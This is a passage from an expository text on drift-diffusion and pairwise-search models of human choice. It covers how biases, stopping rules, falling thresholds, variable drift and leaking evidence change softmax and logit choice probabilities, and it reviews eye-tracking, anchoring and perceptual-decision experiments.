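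In the notation of the previous section, the log-odds of a biased comparison are βδ + B, where B is what the bias adds. The βδ terms always cancel around a triangle, so unbiased comparisons pass the test automatically. Biased ones pass only if their B terms cancel too. The bias for chocolate over the apple must then equal the bias for chocolate over the nuts plus the bias for the nuts over the apple. If so, each snack x has a bias constant ς(x) of its own, and the stationary distribution is softmax with that constant added:

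m(a, A) = exp(βv(a) + ς(a)) / Σ exp(βv(x) + ς(x)).

This condition is enough at a single deadline. The constants stay the same at every deadline only if the Gibbs transition of each starting point does not depend on the time available.

Suppose the three snacks are equally good and β = 1. The chooser starts at 0.5 in favour of chocolate when comparing it with nuts, and at 0.5 in favour of nuts when comparing them with the apple, so the favourite wins 75 per cent of the time in both cases, which is odds of 3 to 1. To pass the test, chocolate must then beat the apple with odds of 9 to 1. This requires a starting point of 0.8, so a chooser who always starts at 0.5 in favour of the favourite fails the test. With the starting point at 0.8, the limiting probabilities of chocolate, nuts and apple are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 for any symmetric way of drawing proposals.

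If she instead starts at 0.5 for the chocolate against the apple as well, one direction of the circle is three times as likely as the other. The limit then depends on how likely she is to propose each comparison. If all proposals are equally likely, the probabilities are 0.60 for the chocolate, 0.26 for the nuts and 0.14 for the apple. If she never compares the chocolate directly with the apple, they are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08 again. Luce's axiom also fails when proposals are equally likely, because the odds of chocolate to nuts are 3 to 1 when only those two are on offer and 2.3 to 1 when the apple is added.

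The test is even harder to pass when the options have unequal values, because a fixed starting point adds a different amount to the log-odds at each value difference. An analyst who suspects biased comparisons should therefore estimate the pairwise choice probabilities for several sets of three options before fitting a softmax with bias constants.

Another kind of bias favours whichever snack she is holding. In *Algorithmic Decision Processes*, Baldassi, Maccheroni and colleagues (2023) let the amount of evidence needed to accept a proposal differ from the amount needed to reject it. Say she accepts when the evidence for the proposal reaches 2 and rejects when the evidence against it reaches 1. She then accepts a proposal that is better by 1 with probability 66.5 per cent, and one that is worse by 1 with probability 9.0 per cent. The ratio of these probabilities is e², or 7.39, so by detailed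 balance the limiting log-odds of the better snack over the worse are 2 for a value difference of 1.

The inverse temperature is the amount of evidence she needs to switch, and the amount she needs to stay has no effect on the limit. Someone who is reluctant to give up her current option therefore chooses more precisely if she has enough time, but under a tight deadline the same reluctance keeps her with her first incumbent.

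Where her search starts and where each comparison starts can therefore have different effects. A habit of looking first at the top left corner of the machine changes μ, and its effect fades as she completes comparisons, but a bias towards chocolate within every comparison still affects her choices in the limit. The 2021 working paper links the two by assuming that μ equals the ex ante probabilities implied by the biased comparisons. The same bias then governs choices made with no time to think and appears as a multiplier in softmax later on. This assumption is convenient, but the algorithm does not require it.

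### Do people compare in pairs?

The main evidence for pairwise search dates from 1975. In *An eye fixation analysis of multialternative choice*, Russo and Rosen recorded the eye movements of 12 student volunteers, who each made 45 choices among six used cars. The screen showed only the make, year and mileage of each car. After a brief look at every car in turn, the students could look wherever they liked. The researchers counted a pair comparison whenever a student's gaze went from one car to another and back.

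In three experiments with four students each, such comparisons made up 73, 65 and 62 per cent of return looks, against about 26 per cent if the students had looked at random. Comparisons among three cars made up only 1.5 per cent. The first experiment required students to remove a car from the screen as soon as they had ruled it out, but the other two did not, so the result doesn't depend on that instruction.

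Looking back and forth does not prove that someone is comparing, so Russo and Rosen replayed the eye movements to two of the students and asked what they had been doing. The students reported a comparison in 95 per cent of cases when their gaze had alternated at least four times in a row between two cars, and in 69 per cent for sequences of three looks. These reports came after the choice and were prompted by the replay, so the students may have been interpreting what they saw on the screen. The random baseline also favours the hypothesis, since eyes tend to move between neighbouring cars anyway, but the gap between 26 and over 60 per cent is large.

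Russo and Rosen also found that the students did not use the sequence of comparisons to eliminate cars one by one. This favours a procedure in which rejected options can return over standard revision.

The students' choice of pairs fits the algorithm less well. In the first experiment, they began by comparing two cars of the same make in 83 per cent of the cases where they could, and two cars of different makes with matching values in only 20 per cent. In a drift-diffusion process with constant noise, two pairs with the same value difference take equally long to compare, so the published algorithm would be equally likely to pick either. The students seem to have picked easy comparisons, as the algorithm is designed to do, but a shared make evidently made a comparison easier in a way that the value difference does not capture. In the third experiment, where cars of the same make were less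 common, the figures were 20 and 12 per cent, which suggests that people adapt their search to the menu.

If one car is similar to another, the second is equally similar to the first, so proposals based on similarity can still be symmetric and lead to softmax. We can't tell from the eye movements whether the students discarded the evidence after each comparison, because someone who builds up a separate impression of every car would also look back and forth between the two leading candidates.

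*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked the eyes of 41 people who had three seconds to choose among 4, 9 or 16 snacks. People looked at snacks without regard to their value and then chose the best one they had seen, with some error. The researchers explain this with a model in which people search first and then choose. They didn't test pairwise comparison. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say existing models do not predict how often people returned to snacks they had already looked at, and they see this as some support for their own algorithm.

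With 16 snacks and three seconds, the softmax limit would predict choices poorly even if people did follow the algorithm. At the rate of the first simulation, a chooser would complete about 13 comparisons. If she drew her proposals with equal probability, any given snack, including the best one, would have a 38 per cent chance of never being considered.

Reutskaja and colleagues also found that people looked first, and more often, at snacks in certain parts of the display, and chose those snacks more often. In the algorithm, looking first at the centre changes only μ, but proposing central snacks more often can make proposals asymmetric, as with the nuts in the middle of the row, and that asymmetry gives central snacks a permanent advantage. An experimenter could separate the two effects by moving the same snack around the display and lengthening the deadline, because only the effect of the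 first look should fade.

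## How the stopping rule changes the softmax limit

In the pairwise search from the previous section, the chooser's choice probabilities approach softmax as the number of comparisons grows, provided she sets that number independently of how the comparisons turn out. If she stops at a deadline instead, then as the deadline gets later, the probabilities approach a limit with extra weight on snacks that take a long time to compare with the others.

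### Stopping after a number of comparisons

Suppose the chooser fixes the number of comparisons before she begins, possibly at random. Baldassi and colleagues proved in 2023 that her choice probabilities converge to softmax if the probability of stopping at each particular number goes to zero. After n comparisons, their distance from softmax (the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ for some ε between 0 and 1. The distance can therefore be large only when n is small, and small values of n become increasingly unlikely. A high average number of comparisons is not enough. If she tosses a coin to decide between no comparisons and a million, then half the time she makes none and takes her first incumbent.

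The theorem also covers comparisons whose outcome is certain. If someone choosing a snack is allergic to nuts and always rejects them instantly, then in the limit she chooses nuts with probability zero and chooses among the other snacks according to softmax.

However, softmax requires that the number of comparisons not depend on their results. Suppose she chooses among the apple, nuts and chocolate again, with values 0, 1 and 2, β = 1 and equally likely proposals, but stops when a snack has survived ten challenges in a row. This rule favours better snacks because a winning streak is evidence that a snack is good, which a rule that only counts comparisons doesn't use. The chocolate survives a single challenge 81 per cent of the time and the nuts 50 per cent, so their chances of surviving ten are about 12 per cent and 0.1 per cent. She ends up with the chocolate about 99 per cent of the time,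 compared with 67 per cent under softmax.

### Stopping by the clock

With a deadline, the number of comparisons she completes also depends on how long they take. With β = 1, a comparison takes 0.462 seconds on average at a value difference of 1 and 0.381 seconds at a difference of 2. The nuts differ in value by 1 from both other snacks, so comparisons with the nuts as incumbent average 0.462 seconds. The apple and the chocolate each differ by 1 from one snack and by 2 from the other, so comparisons with either as incumbent average 0.421 seconds.

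The table follows a chooser through 1,000 comparisons after her starting point has stopped mattering.

| Incumbent | Comparisons | Mean duration (s) | Total time (s) | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 90 | 0.421 | 38 | 8.8% |
| Nuts | 245 | 0.462 | 113 | 26.2% |
| Chocolate | 665 | 0.421 | 280 | 65.0% |

A distant deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment of this sequence, so it is more likely to fall in a long comparison than in a short one. She takes the incumbent when the deadline comes, so her probability of taking each snack is the share of time it is the incumbent. This moves the limit from (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) to (0.088, 0.262, 0.650).

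In general, if proposals are symmetric, the limiting probability of a is

exp(βv(a)) τ̄(a) / Σ exp(βv(x)) τ̄(x),

where τ̄(a) is the mean duration of comparisons in which a is the incumbent. If proposals are not symmetric, the stationary probability of each option replaces exp(βv).

Baldassi and colleagues conjectured this formula in their 2020 note, supporting it with a heuristic argument and simulations. They proved it in 2023 by treating each pair of incumbent and proposal as a state that lasts for a random time. The proof applies whenever these durations have a probability density, as they do in a drift-diffusion process.

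The result is no longer a logit in value, because the log-odds are 0.91 for chocolate over nuts and 1.09 for nuts over apple, although the value difference is 1 in both cases. Baldassi and colleagues point out that the formula is equivalent to a softmax with a bias of ln τ̄(a) towards each option a. An analyst who fitted such a model might conclude that the chooser has a slight habit of taking nuts, when the nuts are just harder to tell apart from the other snacks.

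The mistake would show up if the menu changed. With only chocolate and nuts on offer, every comparison involves the same pair, so the durations cancel and the odds of chocolate to nuts are 2.72 to 1. Adding the apple lowers the odds to 2.48 to 1, which violates Luce's axiom.

The effect is small here. An observer would need about four thousand choices for the change in the chocolate's share to equal two standard errors. The effect grows with the threshold. At β = 3, the clock lowers the chocolate's limiting probability from 95.0 to 93.7 per cent and raises the nuts' from 4.7 to 6.0 per cent.

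With unbiased comparisons and equally likely proposals, the clock can change the log-odds between two options by at most about 24 per cent of βδ, so it can't reverse their order. This is because the logarithm of the mean comparison time falls by at most about 0.235 for each unit of βδ, and the distances of two options from any third differ by at most the distance between the two.

Time spent finding and looking at the next snack weakens the effect because it makes the comparison durations more alike. If every comparison took an extra 0.35 seconds, the chocolate's limiting probability would be 0.657, roughly halfway between its value without the extra time and the softmax value.

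### Proposals that offset the clock

The algorithm of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also stops at a deadline, but its limit is softmax because the chooser makes slow comparisons less often. If one comparison takes twice as long as another, she makes it half as often, so both take up the same total time.

Let τ(a,b) be the mean time needed to compare a with b, and suppose a is proposed against the incumbent b with probability Q(a|b) = w/τ(a,b), where w is the same for every pair. Each possible proposal then contributes Q(a|b)τ(a,b) = w seconds to the mean duration. On a menu of n options, the mean duration is (n − 1)w whichever option is the incumbent, so it cancels from the formula.

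The cancellation is only approximate, because the proposal probabilities must add up to one. With the three snacks, w can be at most 0.209. At that value, the proposal probabilities add up to one when she holds the apple or the chocolate, but only to 0.904 when she holds the nuts. In the remaining 9.6 per cent of cases, she compares the nuts with themselves. Baldassi and colleagues assume that such a comparison takes almost no time. If she instead treated it as a tie and spent half a second on it, comparisons would average 0.466 seconds when she holds the nuts and 0.418 seconds when she holds another snack, so the nuts would again get too much weight.

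She could avoid this by scaling the proposal probabilities separately for each incumbent, so that she never proposes the snack she is holding. Proposals would then no longer be symmetric, and if she stopped after many comparisons, the limiting probabilities would be 0.092, 0.226 and 0.681, which are not softmax. If she instead stopped at a late deadline, the effects of the asymmetry and the comparison durations would cancel exactly, and the limit would be softmax.

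### Stopping early after a random number of comparisons

Under a fixed deadline, the choice probabilities generally have no simple formula before the limit. There is one if the decision-maker instead has the same probability ζ′ (distinct from the starting point ζ) of continuing before each comparison. The number of comparisons then has a *geometric distribution* with mean ζ′/(1 − ζ′).

Let p be the list of her choice probabilities. With probability 1 − ζ′ she makes no comparison and takes her first incumbent, which follows μ. Otherwise, she makes at least one. Because her chance of continuing never changes, her incumbent just before the last comparison also follows p. That comparison turns p into Mp, where M is the *transition matrix*, a table of the probabilities of moving from each incumbent to the next. So

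p = (1 − ζ′)μ + ζ′Mp,

and solving for p gives

p = (1 − ζ′)(I − ζ′M)⁻¹μ.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of probabilities unchanged. Baldassi and colleagues credit Valkanova (2020) with the first proof of this formula. For the three snacks, M is as follows.

| Next incumbent | From apple | From nuts | From chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.194 | 0.134 | 0.060 |
| Nuts | 0.366 | 0.500 | 0.134 |
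| Chocolate | 0.440 | 0.366 | 0.806 |

The next table gives the choice probabilities of someone who starts with the apple.

| Chance of continuing ζ′ | Mean number of comparisons | Apple | Nuts | Chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.575 | 0.163 | 0.262 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.293 | 0.229 | 0.479 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.142 | 0.243 | 0.614 |
| Approaching 1 | Unlimited | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |

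The formula gives μ at ζ′ = 0 and approaches softmax as ζ′ approaches 1. The mean decision time is the mean number of comparisons times the p-weighted average of the durations τ̄. For ζ′ = 0.8, this is 4 × 0.431, or about 1.7 seconds.

Convergence is slow. With a geometric number of comparisons that averages four, the apple's probability is 0.293, mainly because she makes no comparison on 20 per cent of occasions. If she made exactly four comparisons, it would be 0.093, which is close to its softmax value. Baldassi and colleagues also derive a formula for a Poisson number of comparisons with mean λ, p = exp(−λ) exp(λM)μ. With λ = 4, she makes no comparison on only 2 per cent of occasions, and the apple's probability is 0.120.

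Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study a softmax with bias constants, in which more time increases only the weight on value. An option that starts with zero probability of being chosen therefore stays at zero. In the geometric formula, a chooser who always starts with the apple can still switch to the chocolate after a single comparison. The two formulas therefore make very different predictions about a strong habit under moderate time pressure.

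### Anchoring as a search stopped early

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result. When people then estimated the number of countries, their answers were biased towards the number on the wheel. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the anchor and adjust their estimate too little.

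Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, suggested that stopping early could be a sensible use of limited time. In their model, a person starts with an estimate and repeatedly considers changing it. She is more likely to accept a change if the new value seems more probable given what she knows. This is a pairwise search like the snack chooser's, with the logarithm of probability in place of βv. If she continued indefinitely, each value would come up in proportion to the probability she assigns it. During the early steps, called *burn-in*, her estimate still depends on where she started.

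How many steps she should take depends on how she weighs time against error. Suppose she starts 20 minutes away from the right answer and each step removes a fifth of the remaining bias on average. If she would accept one more minute of error to save a step, she should stop after seven steps, with a bias of 4.2 minutes, because the eighth would remove only 0.84 minutes. If she would accept two more minutes, she should stop after four, with a bias of 8.2 minutes. She can't know in advance how far off she is, so she has to choose a number of steps that works well on average. With that number fixed, the remaining bias is proportional to the distance between the anchor and the right answer.

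The model assumes that every step takes equally long, so stopping by the clock and stopping by count lead to the same result.

### Testing the account with buses

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people adjust more when errors are penalized and less when time is penalized. Online participants saw a bus timetable, ten earlier departure times and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when he would get on a bus. Depending on the block of trials, they lost 30 points per second, points in proportion to their error, both, or neither. The points determined a small bonus, with 100 points worth one cent in the first experiment.

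The first experiment provided no anchor. In the second, participants first said whether the passenger would leave before or after an anchor time, set three minutes after the scheduled departure of either the first or the second bus. The researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or had incomplete data, leaving 24 participants in the first experiment and 43 in the second. They estimated what fraction of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time participants covered.

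| Costs | No anchor provided | Anchor provided |
|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor error | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Error only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

Both costs had the predicted effects in both experiments (all p ≤ 0.0014). The result for provided anchors matters because Epley and Gilovich had argued that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves.

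The differences between the percentages are easier to interpret than the percentages themselves. The researchers measured adjustment by how steeply the predictions rose with the actual departure time, but a computer drew that time at random and participants couldn't know it. Even a perfect forecaster would predict something near the average departure time for each situation, so her predictions would also rise by less than one minute for each minute of actual delay. A figure of 58 per cent therefore doesn't show that people made only 58 per cent of the adjustment they could have made. The differences between conditions avoid this problem because the forecasts were equally difficult on average. However, careless clicking when errors carried no penalty would also flatten the slope, even if nobody adjusted from an anchor.

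The second experiment gives a more direct reason for doubt. In the researchers' example timetable, the buses leave 20 minutes apart, so the high and low anchors are also 20 minutes apart. If people had started from these anchors and covered only about 28 per cent of the distance, as the researchers estimate, their average predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. The averages were 12.06 minutes after a high anchor and 10.03 after a low one, a difference of about two minutes. The anchors clearly had some effect, but most people probably didn't start from them.

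Lieder and colleagues also acknowledge that, with two levels of each cost, they can't tell whether people fine-tune the number of adjustments or merely switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

### Does more time reduce anchoring?

If anchoring comes from stopping early, giving people less time should increase it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants in total and could not confirm it (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). The anchoring effect disappeared in two of the studies, where people could respond faster because they answered on a visual scale or chose between two options.

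The model they tested assumes that people only adjust away from the anchor, whereas in the sampling model they can also move back towards it. In both models, though, estimates should on average stay closer to the anchor when people have less time, so the results count against the sampling model too. It could still be right if people finish adjusting before the shortest deadline, but then early stopping would not explain the bias that remains. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the insufficient adjustment model, though they still consider adjustment models the most promising approach to anchoring.

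Evidence on mental effort is mixed too. Epley and Gilovich found that people adjusted less when their mental resources were depleted. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) reports that grogginess after being woken at night did not increase anchoring, although it should make adjusting harder.

The bus experiments and the time-pressure studies do not directly contradict each other. In the bus experiments, people decided when to stop, and a cost on time may have changed how carefully they worked as well as how long they took. In the time-pressure studies, the researchers varied the time available, which is closer to what the sampling account is about. These studies also had far more participants, so at present they are stronger evidence against the account than the bus experiments are for it.

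Other researchers have kept the short search but changed the stopping rule. *The samplr package* (2026) explains that Bruckner, Nassar, Li and Eppinger study people who repeatedly estimate a quantity that may change, such as the quality of a restaurant that may have a new cook. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (2025) describes a sampling model in which a person stops when new samples no longer improve her predictions enough. If she starts from her previous estimate, she tends to repeat it, and if an outside cue sets her starting point, she stays too close to the cue. This rule depends on what the samples reveal, so the theorem about counting comparisons does not apply.

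## Changing thresholds, variable drift and leaking evidence

The exact logit for two options requires a constant threshold, the same drift every time a pair comes up, and evidence that stays in the running total until the decision. Real decisions probably violate all three conditions to some extent. The choice curve often still looks like a logit, but its slope no longer equals the threshold.

### Thresholds that fall during a decision

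Suppose our snack chooser grows impatient while she compares the chocolate with the nuts, so her threshold b(t) falls as time t passes. The mirror-image argument still works if we apply it to one decision time at a time. A path that first reaches +b(t) at time t has a mirror image that first reaches −b(t) at the same moment, and the original is exp(δb(t)) times as likely. Among decisions made at time t, therefore,

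ln(P(a)/P(b)) = δ b(t).

*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) derives this formula from Bayes' rule. The formula implies that, for a given pair, slower decisions are less accurate if the threshold falls, more accurate if it rises and equally accurate if it stays constant.

Each decision time thus has its own exact logit, with inverse temperature b(t). The overall choice probability averages these logits:

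P(a) = ∫ f(t; δ) / (1 + exp(−δ b(t))) dt,

where f(t; δ) is the density of decision times. This average is not a logit, because f depends on δ. When one snack is much better, she decides sooner, while her threshold is still high.

The table shows the result for a threshold that starts at 2 and falls steadily to zero over two seconds.

| Value difference δ | Mean decision time (s) | Mean threshold at the decision | P(a) | Log-odds |
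|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.21 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.26 | 0.775 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.39 | 0.932 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.998 | 6.07 |

For close pairs, the log-odds grow by about 1.21 per unit of value. A logit with that slope would predict log-odds of 4.8 at a difference of 4, which means an error rate of 0.8 per cent. The true rate is 0.2 per cent. Few data sets are large enough to show this difference in error rates. The effect is much easier to see if we sort the choices by decision time. At δ = 1, she picks the better snack in 82 per cent of decisions made after half a second, but in only 62 per cent of those made after 1.5 seconds.

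The formula assumes that the threshold changes smoothly. If it drops suddenly, some paths are already beyond the new threshold, and they end with varying amounts of evidence. The extreme case is a deadline at which she chooses by the sign of the evidence, which amounts to a sudden drop to zero. For thresholds that change in steps, Srivastava and colleagues calculate the choice probabilities stage by stage, treating the evidence in decisions still unfinished at the end of one stage as a random starting point for the next.

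Some researchers describe impatience as an *urgency signal* instead. *Of monkeys and men* describes one version, in which a signal u(t) that grows with time multiplies the accumulated evidence Z, while the threshold β stays fixed. This is equivalent to a falling threshold, because u(t)Z reaches β exactly when Z reaches β/u(t).

### When a falling threshold is the best policy

In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, each second of thinking reduces a person's payoff by a fixed amount c, and the best threshold for her depends on what she knows before she starts.

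Suppose she knows that one snack is better by exactly 1 but not which one. Her log-odds that the chocolate is better then equal Z, however long she took to reach that total. If Z is back at zero after nine seconds, she has as much to gain from further thought as she did at the start. A constant threshold is therefore optimal.

Now suppose she doesn't know how far apart the snacks are. She starts out thinking that each value is normally distributed with variance 1. After t seconds, her best estimate of the value difference is Z/(1 + t), with a standard deviation of √(2/(1 + t)). After nine seconds, that standard deviation has shrunk from 1.41 to 0.45. If Z is at zero then, the snacks are probably almost equally good, so she has little to gain by finding out which is better. The optimal threshold therefore eventually falls toward zero. Late in a decision it is close to 1/(2c(1 + t)), so with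 a cost of 0.05 per second it is about 1 after nine seconds and 0.5 after 19.

The optimal threshold can rise at first. The estimated difference at which she should stop always shrinks with time, but an estimate of a given size takes more net evidence as t grows, because Z is divided by 1 + t. Early on, the second effect can be larger. For one participant in the data that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, the best-fitting optimal threshold rose before it fell.

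An approaching deadline is another reason to lower the threshold, since a chooser who waits too long may lose the chance to choose. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of random stimuli account for trial-to-trial variability* interprets falling thresholds in this way and notes that their overall shape is still unclear. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that essentially any threshold is optimal for some cost of time that varies during the decision, so optimality alone does little to determine the shape. The prediction that the threshold falls therefore depends on assuming a constant cost.

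### Do thresholds fall in practice?

Fudenberg and colleagues looked for falling thresholds in an experiment by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, in which 39 hungry people rated 70 foods and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. They set the drift equal to the difference in ratings and gave the threshold the form 1/(g + ht), which is constant if h = 0. The estimate of h differed significantly from zero for 36 of the 39 people. The direct evidence was weaker, since only 12 people showed a significant difference in mean decision time between correct choices and errors, although all 12 were faster when correct.

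The fits also assume that the ratings measure value exactly. If someone's ratings are imprecise, her drift varies among pairs with the same rating difference, which also makes slow decisions less accurate. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a later experiment by Bhui that avoids this problem. People judged moving dots and earned more when the motion was stronger, so Bhui knew the true payoff difference. Quick decisions were again more accurate, and a falling threshold fitted better than a constant one.

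Comparisons that allow the drift to vary have often favoured fixed thresholds. *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Hawkins and colleagues, 2015) compared fixed and falling thresholds using data from humans and monkeys in three kinds of task. The data supported fixed thresholds overall, but the answer seemed to depend on the procedure, including how much practice the subjects had. *Comparing fixed and collapsing boundary versions of the diffusion model* (Voskuilen, Ratcliff and Smith, 2016) examined six experiments with people and found that the threshold was fixed or barely fell in five of them.

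Part of the difficulty is that nondecision time and the threshold's shape can compensate for each other in a fit. If the threshold falls over time, a small error in the estimated nondecision time changes the assumed amount of evidence at the moment of choice, which doesn't happen with a fixed threshold. In recent simulations, researchers could not reliably recover the starting level of a falling threshold from choices and response times, even with 1,000 trials, but they could after adding a rough measurement of nondecision time for each trial. When they obtained such measurements from scalp recordings in two perceptual experiments, falling thresholds fitted better than a fixed threshold with variable drift.

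Falling thresholds seem most plausible when people face a deadline. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* reports that falling thresholds fit value-based choices under a deadline well, as they had fit choices about moving dots. The same falling threshold worked in every condition. As the title suggests, an analyst who uses the wrong model may conclude that people adjust their control between conditions when they do not.

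Neural recordings also show signs of urgency. According to *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, a later experiment by Hanks and colleagues found that part of the rise in LIP activity did not depend on the evidence. This part occurred for both options and was steeper under speed pressure. Activity still converged to a common level just before the response, but if some of it builds up with time alone, less evidence is needed to reach that level later in the trial. A constant firing rate at the moment of choice is therefore compatible with a falling threshold for net evidence.

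### Drift that varies between trials

Our snack chooser may find chocolate more appealing on some days than on others, or pay more attention to it. Suppose that on each occasion she draws her drift from a normal distribution with mean δ and standard deviation η, and then keeps it until she decides. Each decision follows the logit rule for its own drift, so her choice frequency is the average

P(a) = E[1/(1 + exp(−βD))], where D is normal with mean δ and standard deviation η.

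This average has no simple formula, but for close pairs it is approximately a logit with inverse temperature

β / √(1 + πβ²η²/8).

With β = 1.442 and η = 1, this is 1.07, about a quarter below the threshold. The table gives the exact log-odds.

| Value difference δ | Log-odds, constant drift | Log-odds, η = 1 | Log-odds, η = 1 and a very high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.05 | 1.67 |
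| 2 | 2.88 | 2.18 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 5.77 | 4.78 | 10.36 |

The last column shows the limit on her accuracy. With a very high threshold, noise within a decision no longer matters, and she errs only when the drift favours the worse snack. Bogacz and colleagues show that this leaves an error rate of Φ(−δ/η), which no threshold or deadline can reduce. At δ = 1 and η = 1, she picks the better snack at most 84 per cent of the time. Doubling her threshold from 1.442 to 2.884 raises her accuracy from 74 to 80 per cent, compared with a rise from 81 to 95 per cent if the drift were constant.

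In this limit, her choices follow a probit rule with scale factor 1/η, as in the older account that adds normal errors to the options' values. For preferences, "error" may be the wrong word, because if she really wants nuts on some days, more thought will not and should not make her choose chocolate on those days.

Variable drift can look like a falling threshold because it also makes errors slow. Most errors happen when the drift is weak, and decisions with a weak drift take longer. Suppose a chooser with a constant threshold of 2 faces many pairs whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. A formula from Fudenberg and colleagues gives her accuracy at decision time t as Φ(2/√(2(1 + t))). She is right 90 per cent of the time when she decides after a quarter of a second and 79 per cent when she decides after two seconds, although her accuracy on any particular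 pair does not depend on decision time. A test for a falling threshold should therefore compare fast and slow decisions about the same pair, although the drift may vary even then.

A starting point that varies between trials has the opposite effect. Errors are then more common when the starting point is near the wrong threshold, so they tend to be fast. Bogacz and colleagues found both patterns in one participant who judged moving dots. When the next trial followed quickly, the estimated threshold was only slightly outside the range of starting points, and errors were faster than correct answers. When each error added a delay of 1.5 seconds, the threshold was about 60 per cent higher and errors were slower than correct answers. This participant's mean drift was more than three times its standard deviation, so variable drift alone would have caused errors on fewer than one trial in a thousand.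 Variability can therefore visibly affect response times while barely limiting accuracy.

### Evidence that leaks away

If our chooser forgets her earlier impressions as she thinks, the running total loses part of its value every second. With a leak rate ℓ, the equation becomes

dZ = (δ − ℓZ) dτ + σ dW.

This is an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*. When ℓ is positive, the total settles around δ/ℓ instead of growing indefinitely, and recent evidence counts most. When ℓ is negative, the current total adds to the drift, so an early lead for one snack tends to grow and early evidence counts most.

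Under a deadline with an unbiased start, the total at time T is still normally distributed. Dividing its mean by its standard deviation gives

P(a) = Φ(δ √(tanh(ℓT/2)/ℓ)).

The choices therefore still follow a probit rule, but its slope levels off over time. With δ = 1 and ℓ = 1, the chooser is right 75 per cent of the time after one second, compared with 76 per cent without a leak. After three seconds, she is right 83 per cent of the time with the leak and 89 per cent without it. With the leak, her accuracy can never exceed Φ(δ/√ℓ), or 84 per cent. The formula gives the same result for ℓ and −ℓ, so a leak and an equally strong self-reinforcement reduce accuracy by the same amount, as Bogacz and colleagues point out.

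With a threshold and no deadline, the effect is less obvious. The odds of chocolate to nuts are now

P(a)/P(b) = ∫ exp(δx + ℓx²/2) dx / ∫ exp(−δx + ℓx²/2) dx,

where both integrals run from 0 to β. Without a leak, this reduces to exp(βδ). With β = 1.442 and ℓ = 1, value differences of 1, 2 and 4 give log-odds of 1.70, 3.34 and 6.47, compared with 1.44, 2.88 and 5.77 without a leak. A leak therefore makes her choices *more* accurate at a given threshold, since the total reaches β only after a strong run of evidence. The curve remains close to a logit, but an analyst who took its slope as the threshold would overestimate the threshold by up to 18 per cent.

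She takes longer to reach this accuracy, averaging 1.53 seconds instead of 1.04 when the snacks are equally good. She could reach it faster by removing the leak and raising her threshold, because a process without a leak is the fastest for any given accuracy. In principle, a leaky chooser could reduce her errors to almost nothing by setting a very high threshold, but Bogacz and colleagues show that her decisions would take impossibly long. With self-reinforcement, even a very high threshold leaves an error rate of Φ(−δ/√|ℓ|).

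Bogacz and colleagues propose a test based on this difference, which compares accuracy at a very late deadline with accuracy in free response when people are told to be as careful as possible. The two should be similar if there is no leak or if evidence reinforces itself, but a leak should make free response more accurate. Another test, based on the timing of evidence, counted against a leak in the monkeys that Kiani and colleagues studied.

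The *urgency-gating model* combines a strong leak with growing urgency. As *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* explains, its evidence fades with a time constant of less than 250 milliseconds, so decisions depend mostly on the most recent evidence. A multiplier that increases with time keeps decisions from taking too long, and acts as a falling threshold. Because the model has both a leak and a falling threshold, its choices don't follow a single logit.

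### Noise that grows with value

When the noise depends on the pair, the log-odds are 2βδ/σ² with a different σ² for each pair. This can make choices between two valuable options less accurate, as we saw earlier. It also bends the choice curve when only one option changes.

Suppose σ² = v(a) + v(b), β = 1 and the nuts have a value of 1. The log-odds of chocolate over nuts are then

2(v(a) − 1)/(v(a) + 1).

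As the chocolate's value rises from 2 to 3, 5 and 9, the log-odds rise from 0.67 to 1.00, 1.33 and 1.60. A logit that matched the log-odds at a value of 2 would give 5.33 at a value of 9. The log-odds stay below 2 however good the chocolate is, so she takes it at most 88 per cent of the time. An analyst might attribute the remaining choices to careless guessing, which also produces a ceiling.

Response times help separate the two explanations. The mean decision time for equally good options is β²/σ², which is 0.5 seconds if both have a value of 1 and 0.05 seconds if both have a value of 10. Occasional guesses would not produce this difference. But faster choices between valuable options are not conclusive, because some models with a separate accumulator for each option also predict them, as *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* notes.

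Choice probabilities can remain exactly logit even if the noise changes during a decision. If our chooser's attention wanders, she may receive both less evidence and less noise for a while. As long as δ and σ² change in proportion, exp(−2δZ/σ²) remains a martingale and the log-odds remain 2βδ/σ², though her decisions take longer. If the drift weakens while the noise stays the same, the odds depend on when the evidence arrived, and the choice probabilities are no longer exactly logit.

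### Deciding on one large sample

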